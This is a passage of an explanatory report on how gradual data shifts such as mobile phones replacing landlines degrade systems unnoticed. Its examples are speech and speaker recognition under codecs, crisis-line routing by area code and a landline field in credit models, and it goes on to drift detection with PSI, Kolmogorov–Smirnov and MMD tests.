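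The second remedy is to adapt the recogniser's parameters. A recogniser of that period stored average feature values for each small part of a speech sound. One way to adapt them is to fit a linear transformation, which can move many averages together and so needs little mobile speech. Another, called maximum a posteriori (MAP) adaptation, moves each average separately, according to how much new speech there is for it:

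new average = (τ × old average + n × average of the new examples) / (τ + n)

Here n is the number of new examples, and a larger τ keeps the average closer to its old value. If τ is 20, five new examples move the average a fifth of the way towards the mobile speech, while 180 examples move it nine-tenths of the way. Sounds that are rare in the mobile recordings therefore stay near their landline values.

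Naito and colleagues found that the linear transformation alone reduced the error on CDMA speech from 7.0% to 5.9%, and adding MAP adaptation reduced it to 4.4%. They concluded that a fixed linear correction could not undo the effect of the codecs, which is consistent with the failure of cepstral mean normalisation.

Adaptation to one codec did not carry over to another. The model adapted to the digital cellular network got 9.9% of CDMA words wrong, more than the unadapted landline model did. It also got 7.9% of words wrong on landline speech, nearly three times the landline model's error rate.

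A telephone service often cannot identify the caller's network. Naito and colleagues therefore ran the landline, CDMA and digital cellular models in parallel on each utterance and kept the result from whichever model fitted best. This worked as well as choosing the right model by hand, and slightly better on digital cellular speech.

The third remedy is to train a single model on speech from every kind of network. Das, Lubensky and Wu (1999), in *Towards robust speech recognition in the telephony network environment*, began with 200 hours of landline speech from about 25,000 people. They tried MAP adaptation with mobile recordings, then built a combined system with data from landlines and the three main American mobile standards. They found the combined system effective on several separate test sets. *Unified speech recognition for the landline and wireless environments* (2002) also reports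 that mixed training gave high accuracy across a range of mobile conditions without reducing accuracy on landlines.

A mixed model has to allow for more variation in each sound, which can make similar sounds harder to tell apart. When Naito and colleagues merged their network-specific models into one, the merged model made more errors on every network than a system that chose a model for each utterance. On CDMA speech, its error rate was 6.2%, compared with 4.4% for the system that chose. However, they averaged models that were already trained instead of training a new one on all the recordings, so the result is weak evidence against mixed training.

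### Checking who is speaking

A speaker verification system scores how closely a caller's voice matches a stored sample, and accepts the caller if the score is above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine callers. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors and rejects genuine callers at the same rate. At an equal error rate of 5%, the system would reject 5% of genuine callers and accept 5% of impostors. A bank would probably choose a stricter threshold, but the equal error rate gives researchers one number for comparing systems.

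The telephone can easily mislead a speaker recognition system, because a microphone or codec affects the sound of every word a caller says, much as the caller's own voice does. This problem existed before most people had mobile phones. In 1996 experiments with Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations, error rates were more than four times higher when people used different handsets for the stored sample and the test call. The gap remained after several standard corrections. Researchers inferred the handset from the calling number, which was reasonable when most numbers belonged to a phone in a fixed place.

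Codecs added another source of mismatch. *Speaker and Language Recognition Using Speech Codec Parameters* (Quatieri, Singer and colleagues, 1999) tested three codecs, at 12.2, 8 and 5.3 kbit/s, on recordings of 50 men and 50 women. Errors generally rose as the bit rate fell. Coding both the training and test speech reduced the errors, but not to the level for uncoded speech, because the codecs had removed or distorted some of the information that distinguishes one voice from another.

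Their system scored each call by comparing two models:

score = log P(speech | claimed speaker) − log P(speech | speakers in general)

Updating only part of a speaker recognition system can do more harm than leaving it alone. When the test calls had passed through a codec, results were generally worse if the claimed speaker's sample had too, but the general model still came from uncoded speech, than if both the sample and the model were uncoded. A likely reason is that the shared codec made an impostor's voice resemble the claimed speaker's sample.

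Quatieri and colleagues traced some of the loss to the postfilter, a final step in the decoder that sharpens the voice's resonances and reduces the noise between them. For the 8 kbit/s codec, removing the postfilter improved verification when training and test speech did not match. With matched speech, removing it made little difference for men and slightly worsened some results for women.

With the same codecs, however, a mismatch between training and test speech did no extra damage when the researchers tested a system that identifies which of 12 languages a person is speaking. The system converts speech into a sequence of sounds, then looks for patterns typical of each language. Moderate distortion apparently affected that sequence less than it affected the fine detail that identifies a voice.

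### Wider-band calls

Later mobile networks made calls clearer with AMR-WB, a wideband codec that carries frequencies from about 50 to 7,000 Hz and restores much of the "s" and "f" sounds. *Automatic Recognition of Wideband Telephone Speech* (Bauer, Abel and colleagues, 2014) used recordings of spontaneous German to simulate narrowband and wideband calls. With 56 hours of training speech, the word error rate was 39.6% for narrowband calls and 36.8% for wideband.

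But a company that had spent years recording narrowband calls would have few wideband ones. With only 14 hours of wideband training speech, the error rose to 42.8% despite the better signal. Adding the other 42 hours as narrowband recordings, converted to the higher sampling rate, reduced it to 40.0%. Using software to estimate the missing high frequencies in those recordings lowered it to 38.8%. With the true high frequencies, the error would have been 38.1%, so the estimates achieved more than half of the possible gain.

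Many recent recognisers are trained mostly on wideband audio, so narrowband calls differ from most of their training data. The latest large versions of Whisper, an open speech recogniser from OpenAI, divide sound into 128 frequency bands up to 8,000 Hz. Between a fifth and a quarter of those bands lie above 4,000 Hz and are almost empty on an ordinary narrowband call. *Itgan at NADI 2026 shared task* (2026) describes a set of Arabic recordings with an effective bandwidth of only about 2,100 Hz, which left 43% of the bands empty.

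### Current speech recognisers on telephone audio

The best recent evidence from real calls comes from Godambe, Choudhary and colleagues (2026). In *Responsible ASR*, they tested each recogniser as supplied on narrowband recordings from an Indian call centre, then trained some models on 50 hours of transcribed calls for each language.

| Recogniser | Word error, Indian English | Word error, Hindi |
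|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3, as supplied | 28.7% | 49.2% |
| NeMo (Nvidia), as supplied | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Google's telephony recogniser, as supplied | 27.2% | 36.9% |
| New model, trained only on the 50 hours | 24.1% | 28.9% |
| NeMo, after further training on the 50 hours | 15.2% | 23.3% |

A new model trained on 50 hours of similar calls did better than all three established recognisers. Telephone audio explains only part of this gap. The calls also contained accents, vocabulary and background noise that were probably rare in the established recognisers' training data, and the researchers had no clear wideband recordings of the same conversations for comparison. Google's system is designed for telephone audio, yet on English it was only slightly better than Whisper, which suggests that much of the error came from the speech itself and not from the phone line. The established recognisers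 are also not the newest models, as Whisper-large-v3 dates from 2023.

The researchers then used two of their trained models to transcribe 5,000 hours of customers' speech. They kept only the recordings on which the two transcripts largely matched, which left 747 hours of English. Adding these recordings to the training data reduced NeMo's English error to 13.2%. The best system, which was first trained on 100,000 hours of untranscribed call-centre audio, reached 12.3%.

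Researchers can separate the effect of the channel from that of the speech by simulating calls, because they can test the same words under different conditions. Marilign and colleagues took 31 hours of studio recordings in Amharic, one of the main languages of Ethiopia, and altered them to sound like telephone calls. The best model's error rose from 40.6% on the original recordings to 79.4% in the worst condition, a simulated 2G call with heavy noise, distortion and short gaps. They report a rise from 23% to 79% in the abstract, but the 23% comes from a different set of recordings.

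In a milder condition, which they called VoLTE after the technology that carries voice over 4G, the same model's error was 49.3%. OmniASR-LLM-7B was the most accurate model on the clean studio speech, with an error of 31.6%, but its error rose to 84.3% in the VoLTE condition. Anyone choosing a recogniser by its score on clean speech would have picked one that was almost useless on these simulated calls. The VoLTE label is misleading because the simulation kept only 200 to 3,500 Hz, about the range of a narrowband call, whereas real VoLTE calls can carry wideband speech.

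*Factors affecting ASR performance* (2026) reports much smaller effects for Indian languages. Simulated 3G narrowband and 4G wideband calls were almost as easy to recognise as the original audio. This is compatible with the Amharic results, because those tests also added noise, electrical hum and sudden changes in volume. For many current recognisers, the narrow band and the codec may therefore matter less than the noise and interruptions that come with them. Neither set of simulations shows how often real mobile calls are that bad.

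Cleaning up the audio can make recognition less accurate. *Factors affecting ASR performance* used neural networks to restore the missing frequencies. The speech sounded better to people, but recognisers made more mistakes. The restored sound may include details that the speaker never produced.

Marilign and colleagues got better results by training the recogniser on a larger collection of Amharic speech and degrading 10% of it to simulate telephone calls. This reduced the error on the worst calls from 79.4% to 60.7%, with most of the improvement coming from the larger collection. Error on ordinary read speech rose slightly, from 23.2% to 25.8%.

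### Current speaker recognition and telephone codecs

Speaker recognition research has also moved away from telephone audio. *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (2025) notes that most of this research uses wideband speech from online videos, although the 2024 evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still included telephone conversations. The best systems now have equal error rates well below 1% on VoxCeleb, a standard test drawn from online videos.

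Other conditions remain much harder. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 publicly available systems on 26 sets of recordings. When the stored sample and the test speech came from different devices or channels, the average equal error rate was between 15.5% and 17.6%. The recordings in that group differ in microphone or device, such as phone or tablet, and are not calls that have passed through a telephone codec, so the result does not measure the effect of mobile networks. It is closer to the old handset problem, which evidently still exists.

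Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested telephone codecs in *InterBias-SV*. In one experiment they used recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech, and averaged the results of 12 models.

| Codec | Typical use | Equal error rate, all ages |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.8% |
| Opus | Internet calls | 11.2% |
| G.711 | Landlines | 11.7% |
| AMR-NB | Mobile phones | 12.4% |
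| GSM | Early digital mobile phones | 12.7% |

For the move to mobiles, the useful baseline is G.711 rather than uncoded speech. Compared with G.711, GSM added 1.0 percentage point and AMR-NB added 0.7. The four codecs ranked in the same order in a second experiment, which used recordings from VoxCeleb. The same benchmark separately tests SBC, AAC and aptX, but those results do not belong in this comparison because these codecs are for Bluetooth headphones and other audio equipment.

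The small differences may understate the problem. Five of the 12 models had no specific training to recognise speakers, and their high error rates raise all the averages. The published code can also return the original audio if a codec fails, and failure counts are available for only some of the results. The tests also did not simulate a radio link. In a separate test of gaps, Kamel and colleagues silenced 10% of the 20-millisecond pieces in both recordings, which raised the average error from 10.8% to 12.0%.

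*ReDimNet2+* (2026) reports that even after extensive training, its speaker verification system had higher error on speech altered by codecs and other distortions than on clean speech. The paper recommends more work with real telephone and internet calls.

The next change could come from neural codecs, which use a trained network to compress and rebuild speech. *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission* (2025) tested several existing verification systems with such codecs. The equal error rate of one widely used system rose from 0.86% to 10.29% at 1.5 kbit/s, about an eighth of the rate of the GSM codec that Quatieri and colleagues tested.

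## Why such changes go unnoticed

Researchers found the errors in landline polls by calling mobile phones as well, and the errors in speech recognition by recording mobile calls. Few organisations routinely make such comparisons, so years can pass before anyone detects a change, and more years before anyone updates the system that relied on the old conditions.

### Three dates for one crisis line

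The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, an American telephone service, shows how far apart these dates can be. Its designers built it to route each call to one of more than 200 regional crisis centres based on the first six digits of the caller's number, the area code and exchange. This worked well when most callers used a landline.

Mobile phones gradually weakened the link between a phone number and a place, so the change has no single date. It sped up in 2003, when American customers became able to keep their numbers when they switched phone companies. People have tended to keep their old numbers since then, according to MEL Magazine.

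Researchers had noticed the change by May 2009, when Christian, Dimock and Keeter reported in *Accurately Locating Where Wireless Respondents Live Requires More Than A Phone Number* that 9% of the people Pew had interviewed by mobile phone lived in a different state from the one their number suggested.

The three-digit number 988 still routed calls by area code when it went live in July 2022. Verizon and T-Mobile began routing calls by location in September 2024 (Axios, *988 begins routing calls based on location*, 2024). The FCC's *Implementation of the National Suicide Hotline Act of 2018* (2024) then required this and gave smaller carriers until December 2026. The system still routed text messages by area code in July 2025, when the FCC (2025) adopted rules requiring carriers to switch to location. Large carriers have 18 months and smaller ones 36 months from the date the rules take effect.

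About 15 years therefore passed between Pew's measurement and the first correction. Pew was concerned about its samples rather than crisis calls, and one organisation's findings don't automatically change another's systems. But lack of awareness explains only part of the delay. In April 2021 the FCC reported to Congress on the privacy, legal and technical problems with transmitting callers' locations. The eventual solution sends only a general area worked out from mobile masts.

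The Lifeline's administrator estimates that 80% of calls come from mobile phones. If one in ten of those came from an out-of-state number, about 8% of all calls would have gone to a centre in the wrong state. In the FCC's example, a caller in California with a Virginia number reached a centre in Virginia. A counsellor still answered, so a count of answered calls would have looked normal, even though the counsellor might not have known which services were available near the caller.

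### A field that keeps its format

Format checks cannot detect that a number's owner has moved away, so Pew's researchers measured how well numbers still indicated location by asking people for their ZIP code and comparing it with the place associated with their number. Christian and colleagues did this for 10,430 landline and 3,460 mobile respondents in autumn 2008. Dost and McGeeney (2016), in *Moving Without Changing Your Cellphone Number*, repeated it for 32,247 mobile respondents from 2013 to 2015.

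| Number points to the wrong… | Landline, 2008 | Mobile, 2008 | Mobile, no landline at home, 2008 | Mobile, 2013–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region of the country | 1% or less | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| State | 1% or less | 9% | 12% | 10% |
| Metropolitan area | – | – | – | About 40% |
| County | 7% | 39% | 43% | – |

Neither ZIP codes nor telephone exchanges follow county boundaries exactly, so some of the county mismatches are measurement errors. The 7% mismatch for landlines gives a rough idea of how many. The rate of state mismatches barely grew between the two studies, which suggests that most of the damage to a typical customer file came from people replacing landlines with mobiles, and less from mobile numbers becoming worse guides to location.

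Suppose a company infers each customer's county from the telephone number, and 90% of the numbers are landlines and the rest are mobile. At the 2008 error rates of 7% for landlines and 39% for mobile phones, it gets about 10% of the counties wrong. If only 20% of the numbers are landlines, it gets about 33% wrong.

The same change can be covariate shift or concept shift, depending on what the company has recorded. If the file includes the type of line, it is covariate shift, because the error rate for each type has stayed the same and only the mix of types has changed. If the file holds only the number, it is concept shift, because the relation between number and county has changed. A company that never stored the type of line cannot easily reconstruct it later.

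It can be even harder to notice when a yes-or-no field loses its meaning. One of the best-known public datasets for credit scoring describes 1,000 loans made in Germany from 1973 to 1975. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), its telephone field records whether a landline was registered in the debtor's name. A registered line may have been a sign of a settled address and a regular income, although even then a "no" could have described somebody whose spouse's name was on the bill. In the United States in late 2023, a "no" would have described at least three-quarters of adults.

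The documentation adds the words "remember that the data are from the 1970s". Users need the reminder because the telephone column contains only ones and twos, which don't show what kind of telephone the bank meant. The older and more widely used Statlog version of the data came with severe errors in its coding information and no background. The South German version corrects the codes, but having a landline today still doesn't mean what it meant in the 1970s.

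### A landline field in a credit model

An invented example shows what happens to a model that uses such a field. At first, 10% of a lender's applicants have no landline, and 30% of them default. The other 90% default at a rate of 10%. Overall, 12% of applicants default. Years later, 76% of applicants have no landline, and the overall default rate is still 12%. The old model continues to assign a risk of 30% to everyone without a landline and 10% to everyone with one, so it predicts

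0.76 × 30% + 0.24 × 10% = 25.2%

This is more than twice the true rate. These totals could arise if 66 of every 100 applicants gave up their landlines but remained just as likely to repay as before.

| Invented example, per 100 applicants | Applicants at first | Defaults at first | Applicants later | Defaults later | Later defaults predicted by the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No landline | 10 | 3 | 76 | 9.6 | 22.8 |
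| Landline | 90 | 9 | 24 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| All | 100 | 12 | 100 | 12 | 25.2 |

In this version nobody's chance of defaulting has changed. The default rate among people without a landline has fallen from 30% to 12.6% only because many reliable borrowers have joined the group.

Any split of the 12 defaults between people with and without landlines involves concept shift. Even if all 12 came from the 76 people without a landline, that group's default rate would be 15.8%, about half the model's 30%. The share of people without a landline has also risen from 10% to 76%, but this is not covariate shift, which would have left the 30% and 10% default rates unchanged and raised the overall rate to 25.2%. It is not label shift either, because the overall default rate has not changed.

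### Test data from the same source

Developers usually test a model on cases held back from training. If they draw both sets from the same records, the test measures how well the model would do on more cases from the same period. A model trained on 800 of the German loans and tested on the other 200 might score well, but the score would apply to customers of the 1970s. Even for that period, it would not show how well the model would do on the bank's ordinary customers, because the sample heavily overrepresents bad loans, which make up 300 of the 1,000.

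*Data*, a chapter of an online credit-scoring textbook, still uses the German loan dataset for some of its examples because any reader can reproduce them. This is harmless for teaching a calculation, but good results on these loans are not evidence that a landline field, or a model that includes one, will work for present-day applicants.

Mobile phones also gave lenders new data. Björkegren and Grissen (2019), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, studied 7,068 customers of a South American phone company who had moved from prepaid plans to monthly bills. All of them had mobile phones, so a field recording phone ownership would have been useless. The researchers turned records of calls and text messages into about 5,500 indicators, such as how much a person called late at night or whether their calls followed a monthly cycle, which might reflect a salary.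 They used these indicators to predict which customers would fall more than 15 days behind with a bill, as 11% did.

The researchers measured success by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who paid. Guessing gives 0.5. Models that used credit bureau records scored between 0.51 and 0.57, while standard models that used the phone records scored between 0.71 and 0.77. To get these scores, the researchers split the customers at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so the training and test customers came from the same months.

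They then trained the models on customers who had switched plans early and tested them on those who switched later.

| Model | AUC, same period | AUC, later period |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records, random forest | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Phone records, logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Phone records, random forest, within-week comparisons | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Phone records, linear regression, within-week comparisons | 0.63 | 0.59 |

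The logistic regression scored best of the four models in the usual test but near the bottom in the later period, probably because it had fit differences between weeks as well as between customers. If customers who switched in one week happened to default more often, any calling pattern specific to that week would appear to predict default. The within-week models avoid this by comparing each customer only with others who switched in the same week.

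The size of the drop is uncertain because Björkegren and Grissen had only one later period to test on. They also had to build the indicators for that test from shorter phone records, which would have lowered the scores somewhat even if nothing else had changed. All the phone models still beat the credit bureau models, which scored 0.55 to 0.58 in that period.

Call records may also lose their meaning over time, as the landline field did. If customers moved their conversations to messaging apps, they would call and text less without becoming less reliable. *Data* warns that many of these newer signals drift quickly.

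### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Comparing a model's predictions with what happened would expose many of these failures. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, found that this is the main way to monitor a model's performance. But *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that in many fields the outcomes come late or are incomplete. A lender that makes three-year loans may wait three years to learn whether this month's customers repaid, and it will have kept using the same model in the meantime. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) mentions the same difficulty for models that predict events far in the future. Researchers can estimate a model's error without outcomes, but the methods rest on assumptions.

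Some outcomes are never observed because the model's own decisions prevent them. Suppose the lender in the invented example refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and so lends only to people with landlines. At first it turns away 10 of every 100 applicants, 7 of whom would have repaid. Later it turns away 76 of every 100, about 66 of whom would have repaid.

The lender's records don't reveal this. The lender makes 24 loans, and 10% of them default, as the model predicted. The model seems accurate because its errors are among the rejected applicants, and the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. The approval rate does fall from 90% to 24%, but a manager who trusts the model could easily conclude that applicants have become riskier.

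Björkegren and Grissen call this the "missing labels" problem. They could study repayment only because the phone company had deliberately offered monthly billing to people with good, bad and no credit histories, to learn about the risks of different customers. Even so, the company chose people who used their phones a good deal, and the researchers could not obtain its exact selection rule.

### Averages and small steps

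Even when outcomes do arrive, they are usually summarized as a single average. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of research on monitoring, notes that failures often occur in one part of the data and go unnoticed in overall figures, so finding them requires looking at subgroups. If a model's error rate rises from 5% to 25% for a group that makes up a twentieth of its cases, its overall error rate rises only from 5% to 6%.

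With area codes, the national average hides large local differences. In Dost and McGeeney's data, 10% of mobile users nationally had a number from another state, but the share was 5% in Michigan and 55% in Washington, D.C. People with out-of-state numbers were also younger and richer than other mobile users, and 55% of them were college graduates, compared with 38% of the others. A company that used area codes to estimate local incomes would therefore count some of its best-paid customers in places they had left.

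It is less clear which groups the routing of crisis calls harmed most. The Lifeline's administrator told the FCC that the old system disproportionately affected several groups at higher risk of suicide, including older adults, young people, and Black and American Indian communities. Pew's data support this for young people, but also show that white adults were more likely than others to have an out-of-state number. The administrator may have meant that a misrouted call does more harm in these groups, but mismatch rates cannot show whether that is true.

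Gradual change is also hard to notice because each month's effect is small compared with random variation. Suppose the lender approves every applicant, makes 1,000 loans a month and learns the outcomes immediately. If the share of applicants without a landline rises steadily from 10% to 76% over 18 years, the gap between predicted and actual default rates grows by about 0.06 percentage points a month. Chance alone would typically move the monthly default rate by about 1 percentage point.

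After three years the gap would be 2.2 points, large enough to distinguish from chance, but only if someone compared the results with the original model's predictions. A manager who compared each month with the one before, or who regularly reset the baseline, could miss it indefinitely.

### What a system cannot learn from its own records

More careful monitoring would solve several of these problems. A lender could report errors by group, keep a fixed baseline and lend to a few people it would normally refuse. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls such a failure incidental, meaning that the available signals could reveal it but nobody has set up the right check. In a structural failure, no calculation on the available signals can distinguish a working system from a failing one.

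A landline-only survey undergoes a structural shift when it can no longer reach part of the population. In the invented poll described earlier, support stayed at 48% whether 10% or 50% of the population had no landline, so any monitor that used only the poll's answers would have produced the same result in both cases.

In practice, pollsters would have some indirect signs of the change. Interviewers might reach more dead numbers each year, and respondents might become older on average than the population in the census. But the age comparison requires data from outside the poll, and pollsters cannot tell from a dead number how its former owner would have voted.

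State polls that use mobile numbers also miss people without the pollster noticing, and Pew measured the problem. In a poll of Maryland based on Maryland numbers, about 18% of the people who answer say they live elsewhere, so the pollster notices and screens them out. But 21% of Maryland's own mobile users have a number from another state. The pollster never calls them and can't detect their absence from the answers collected. Dost and McGeeney could count them only because they had national surveys that included numbers from every state.

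A second source can reveal an error only if it does not share the first source's limitation. Another firm's landline poll would probably be wrong by the same amount and so agree with the first. The National Health Interview Survey was useful because its interviewers visited people at home, and Pew's ZIP codes were useful because they did not come from the telephone number.

It is hard to say how common silent failures are in general. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that people found them only through audits, complaints or manual reviews. The incidents come from sources such as court documents and regulatory filings, and they involve many kinds of fault besides distribution shift. They also necessarily exclude failures that nobody discovered.

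### When the update looks like an event

When an organisation corrects its system, the effect of years of gradual change appears in a single day. If the invented lender replaced its old model with one that correctly estimated everyone's risk at below 20%, it would go from approving 24% of applicants to approving all of them. This would look like a sudden boom on a chart of its lending, even though the applicants were the same sort of people as the day before. The 2011 break in American health trends had the same kind of cause.

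The new routing of crisis calls could make the number of calls appear to fall in one place and rise in a neighbouring one, with no change in anyone's need for help. Of every 100 Washington residents with a mobile phone in Dost and McGeeney's data, 45 had a Washington number. Those 45 made up 39% of the people with Washington numbers, so there were about 115 people with Washington numbers for every 100 residents with mobiles. If everyone were equally likely to call 988, counting calls by location instead of by number would reduce Washington's mobile calls by about 13%. The same calculation gives a fall of 5% in New Hampshire and a rise of 4% in Maryland. These are rough figures based on data from 2013 to 2015.

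Crisis centres and researchers both need to know about such changes. UNH Law's *988 and the Future of Geolocation Services* lists call volume among the matters for New Hampshire to consider. *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Purtle, Mauri and colleagues, 2025) assigned calls to states by the first six digits of the phone number and acknowledges this as a limitation. Its rates for 2024 ranged from 12.5 contacts per 1,000 people in Delaware to 45.3 in Alaska. Errors of the size estimated for Washington could not explain a gap that wide, but a change of a few per cent from one year to the next could easily come from the method of counting.

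The problem can also affect models that take these counts as inputs. *Hindcasts and forecasts of suicide mortality in US* uses monthly calls per state, again located by the first six digits. If the data supplier began to assign calls by the new routing, the state counts would suddenly rise or fall for reasons unrelated to suicide risk. National location-based routing began in November 2024, so an analyst who knows that date can at least check whether a sudden change coincides with it.

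## Detecting a change by comparing new data with old

An organisation can notice a gradual change much sooner if someone regularly compares new records with a fixed set of old ones. Statisticians call this the two-sample problem, which *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) describes as deciding whether two samples come from different distributions. In monitoring, the first sample is the reference data, often the model's training data, and the second is a new batch, such as last month's loan applications. A drift detector is a procedure that raises an alarm when the two samples appear to come from different distributions.

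Two samples differ a little even when nothing has changed, so a detector must allow for chance. Most do this with a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. A test that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5% gives a false alarm for about one unchanged batch in 20. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. Power rises with the number of cases.

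### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current applicants resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. An analyst sorts a column into categories, or cuts a numerical column into bins, and compares the share of cases in each. If q is a category's share in the reference data and P is its share in the new batch, the index is the sum over all categories of

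(P − q) × ln(P/q)

The two factors always have the same sign, so increases and decreases both add to the total.

In an invented example, mobile numbers rise from 20% to 35% of the telephone numbers on loan applications, and landline numbers fall from 80% to 65%. The index is

0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) + (−0.15) × ln(0.65/0.80) ≈ 0.115

A rule of thumb treats a value below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and anything higher as a substantial one. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) trace this rule to the credit-scoring writer Lewis. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2 instead. In *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, Ba (2026) points out that the usual limits of 0.1 and 0.25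 have no statistical justification, because the error rates they produce depend on the number of cases and categories.

The choice of reference data matters at least as much as the limits. With late 2005 as the reference, the index for the share of American adults in wireless-only homes is 0.19 for late 2009 and 0.37 for early 2011. An analyst who compared late 2023 only with late 2022 would get 0.006.

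The index becomes infinite if a category is present in one sample and absent from the other. Software usually replaces the zero with a tiny number, and the result depends on the number chosen. Suppose a category falls from 1% of cases to none. If the zero is replaced with one in a million, as *Harbormaster* (2026) does in a monitoring system for shipping data, this category alone adds 0.09 to the index. If it is replaced with one in 10,000, the category adds 0.05. When some categories are small, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite. This stability comes with lower sensitivity to change, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025).

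The index also does not depend on the order of the bins, so applicants moving into the next age group can count as much as the same number moving into the oldest one.

### Statistical significance and the size of a change

Ba, building on a 2021 result by Yurdakul and Naranjo, shows how to turn the index into a significance test. With n cases in the reference data, m in the new batch and r categories, the quantity

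nm/(n + m) × PSI

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom if nothing has changed. With two categories, its square root is close to the familiar z-score, which lies more than 1.96 from zero in only 5% of unchanged batches.

| Invented change in mobile share | Cases in each batch | PSI | nm/(n + m) × PSI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 35% | 100 | 0.115 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
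| 20% to 21% | 100,000 | 0.0006 | 31 | 5.5 |

The one-point rise is much stronger evidence of a change than the 15-point rise. Chance could hardly produce a one-point rise between batches of 100,000, but it would produce a 15-point rise between batches of 100 about once in 60 comparisons. Even so, few lenders would want to rebuild a model because of a one-point rise.

Du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar example, in which the share of men among a bank's customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each sample. They report a p-value of 0.15%, but their procedure treats the old share as exact, although it also comes from a sample. Allowing for chance in both samples would raise the p-value to about 2.5%, which is still below the usual 5% limit. Ba calculates that treating the old shares as exact raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 31% when there are five categories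 and samples of equal size.

One remedy is to use a measure of change that does not depend on the number of cases. For each category, du Pisanie and colleagues divide the size of the change in share by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the old share. They then average the results, using the old shares as weights, and suggest treating an average above 0.1 as important in practice. The rise from 20% to 35% gives 0.375, and the rise from 20% to 21% gives 0.025.

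*Harbormaster* reports drift if the index is at least 0.25, or if it is at least 0.1 and a significance test gives a p-value below 5%. The first condition can still cause false alarms in small batches. When an analyst compares 50 new cases with a very large reference sample, the index for ten bins averages about 0.18 even if nothing has changed, so chance will often push it above 0.25.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

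For a numerical column, such as age or the length of a call, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test avoids the need to choose bins. Let F(x) be the share of cases with a value of x or less. The test calculates F for each sample and finds the largest gap between them:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

Suppose 40% of a clinic's old calls and 55% of its new calls last two minutes or less, and the gap is no wider at any other length. Then D is 0.15. To find the p-value, *Harbormaster* uses a standard approximation, which multiplies D by

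√N + 0.12 + 0.11/√N, where N = nm/(n + m)

A result above about 1.36 is significant at the 5% level. With 100 calls in each sample, the result is 1.08 and the p-value is 19%. With 1,000 calls in each, the result is 3.4 and the p-value is far below one in a million.

A test of only the two-minute mark would have given a p-value of about 3% with 100 calls. The KS test is less sensitive at any one point because it uses the widest gap across all call lengths, and a wide gap is more likely to occur by chance at some length than at one chosen in advance. But it can detect a change even when the analyst does not know where to look.

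The test needs values with a natural order. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a variable that records whether customers applied for credit at a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call. These categories have no natural order, so the size of D depends on the order the analyst picks. The PSI or a chi-squared test suits such a variable better.

The KS test and the PSI normally compare one column at a time, so they miss changes in how columns relate to each other. Suppose half of a lender's customers are young and half have no landline, in both the old data and the new. In the old data, nearly all the customers without landlines might be young, while in the new data, age and landline ownership might be unrelated. Checking each column separately would not reveal this change, because both shares are still half.

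### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are. A common choice gives 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows:

k(a,b) = exp(−distance² / σ)

The analyst often sets σ to the median distance between records. The squared discrepancy is then

MMD² = average similarity of two old records + average similarity of two new records − 2 × average similarity of an old and a new record

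If old and new records come from the same distribution, an old record and a new one are as similar on average as two records from the same sample, so the difference in average similarity is close to zero.

Suppose the similarity of two applications is 1 if they list the same type of line and 0 otherwise. When the share of mobile numbers rises from 20% to 35%, two old applications match with probability 0.68 (0.2² + 0.8²), two new ones with probability 0.545, and an old and a new one with probability 0.59. The squared discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.545 − 2 × 0.59, or 0.045.

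This number is hard to interpret on its own, so analysts usually apply a permutation test. They pool the old and new records, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculate the discrepancy. After several hundred repetitions, the p-value is roughly the share of random splits that give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one.

Gretton and colleagues prove that with a suitable kernel, including the one above, the discrepancy between two populations is zero only if their distributions are identical. So in principle, the method can detect any change in the columns it uses, including a change in how they relate to each other. Without such a kernel, the method can miss changes. For example, a kernel based on second-degree polynomials cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has many more extreme values.

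The guarantee doesn't cover how many cases the test needs. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows that power falls as the number of columns grows if the difference between the distributions stays comparable. A likely reason is that a change in a few columns has little effect on distances that also depend on hundreds of others.

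The test is also slow on large datasets, because it compares every record with every other. Two samples of 1,000 records make about 2 million pairs, and two samples of 100,000 make about 20 billion. Faster versions approximate the kernel. Some use random features, while *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) uses a smaller set of points to represent the data.

### A classifier that separates old from new

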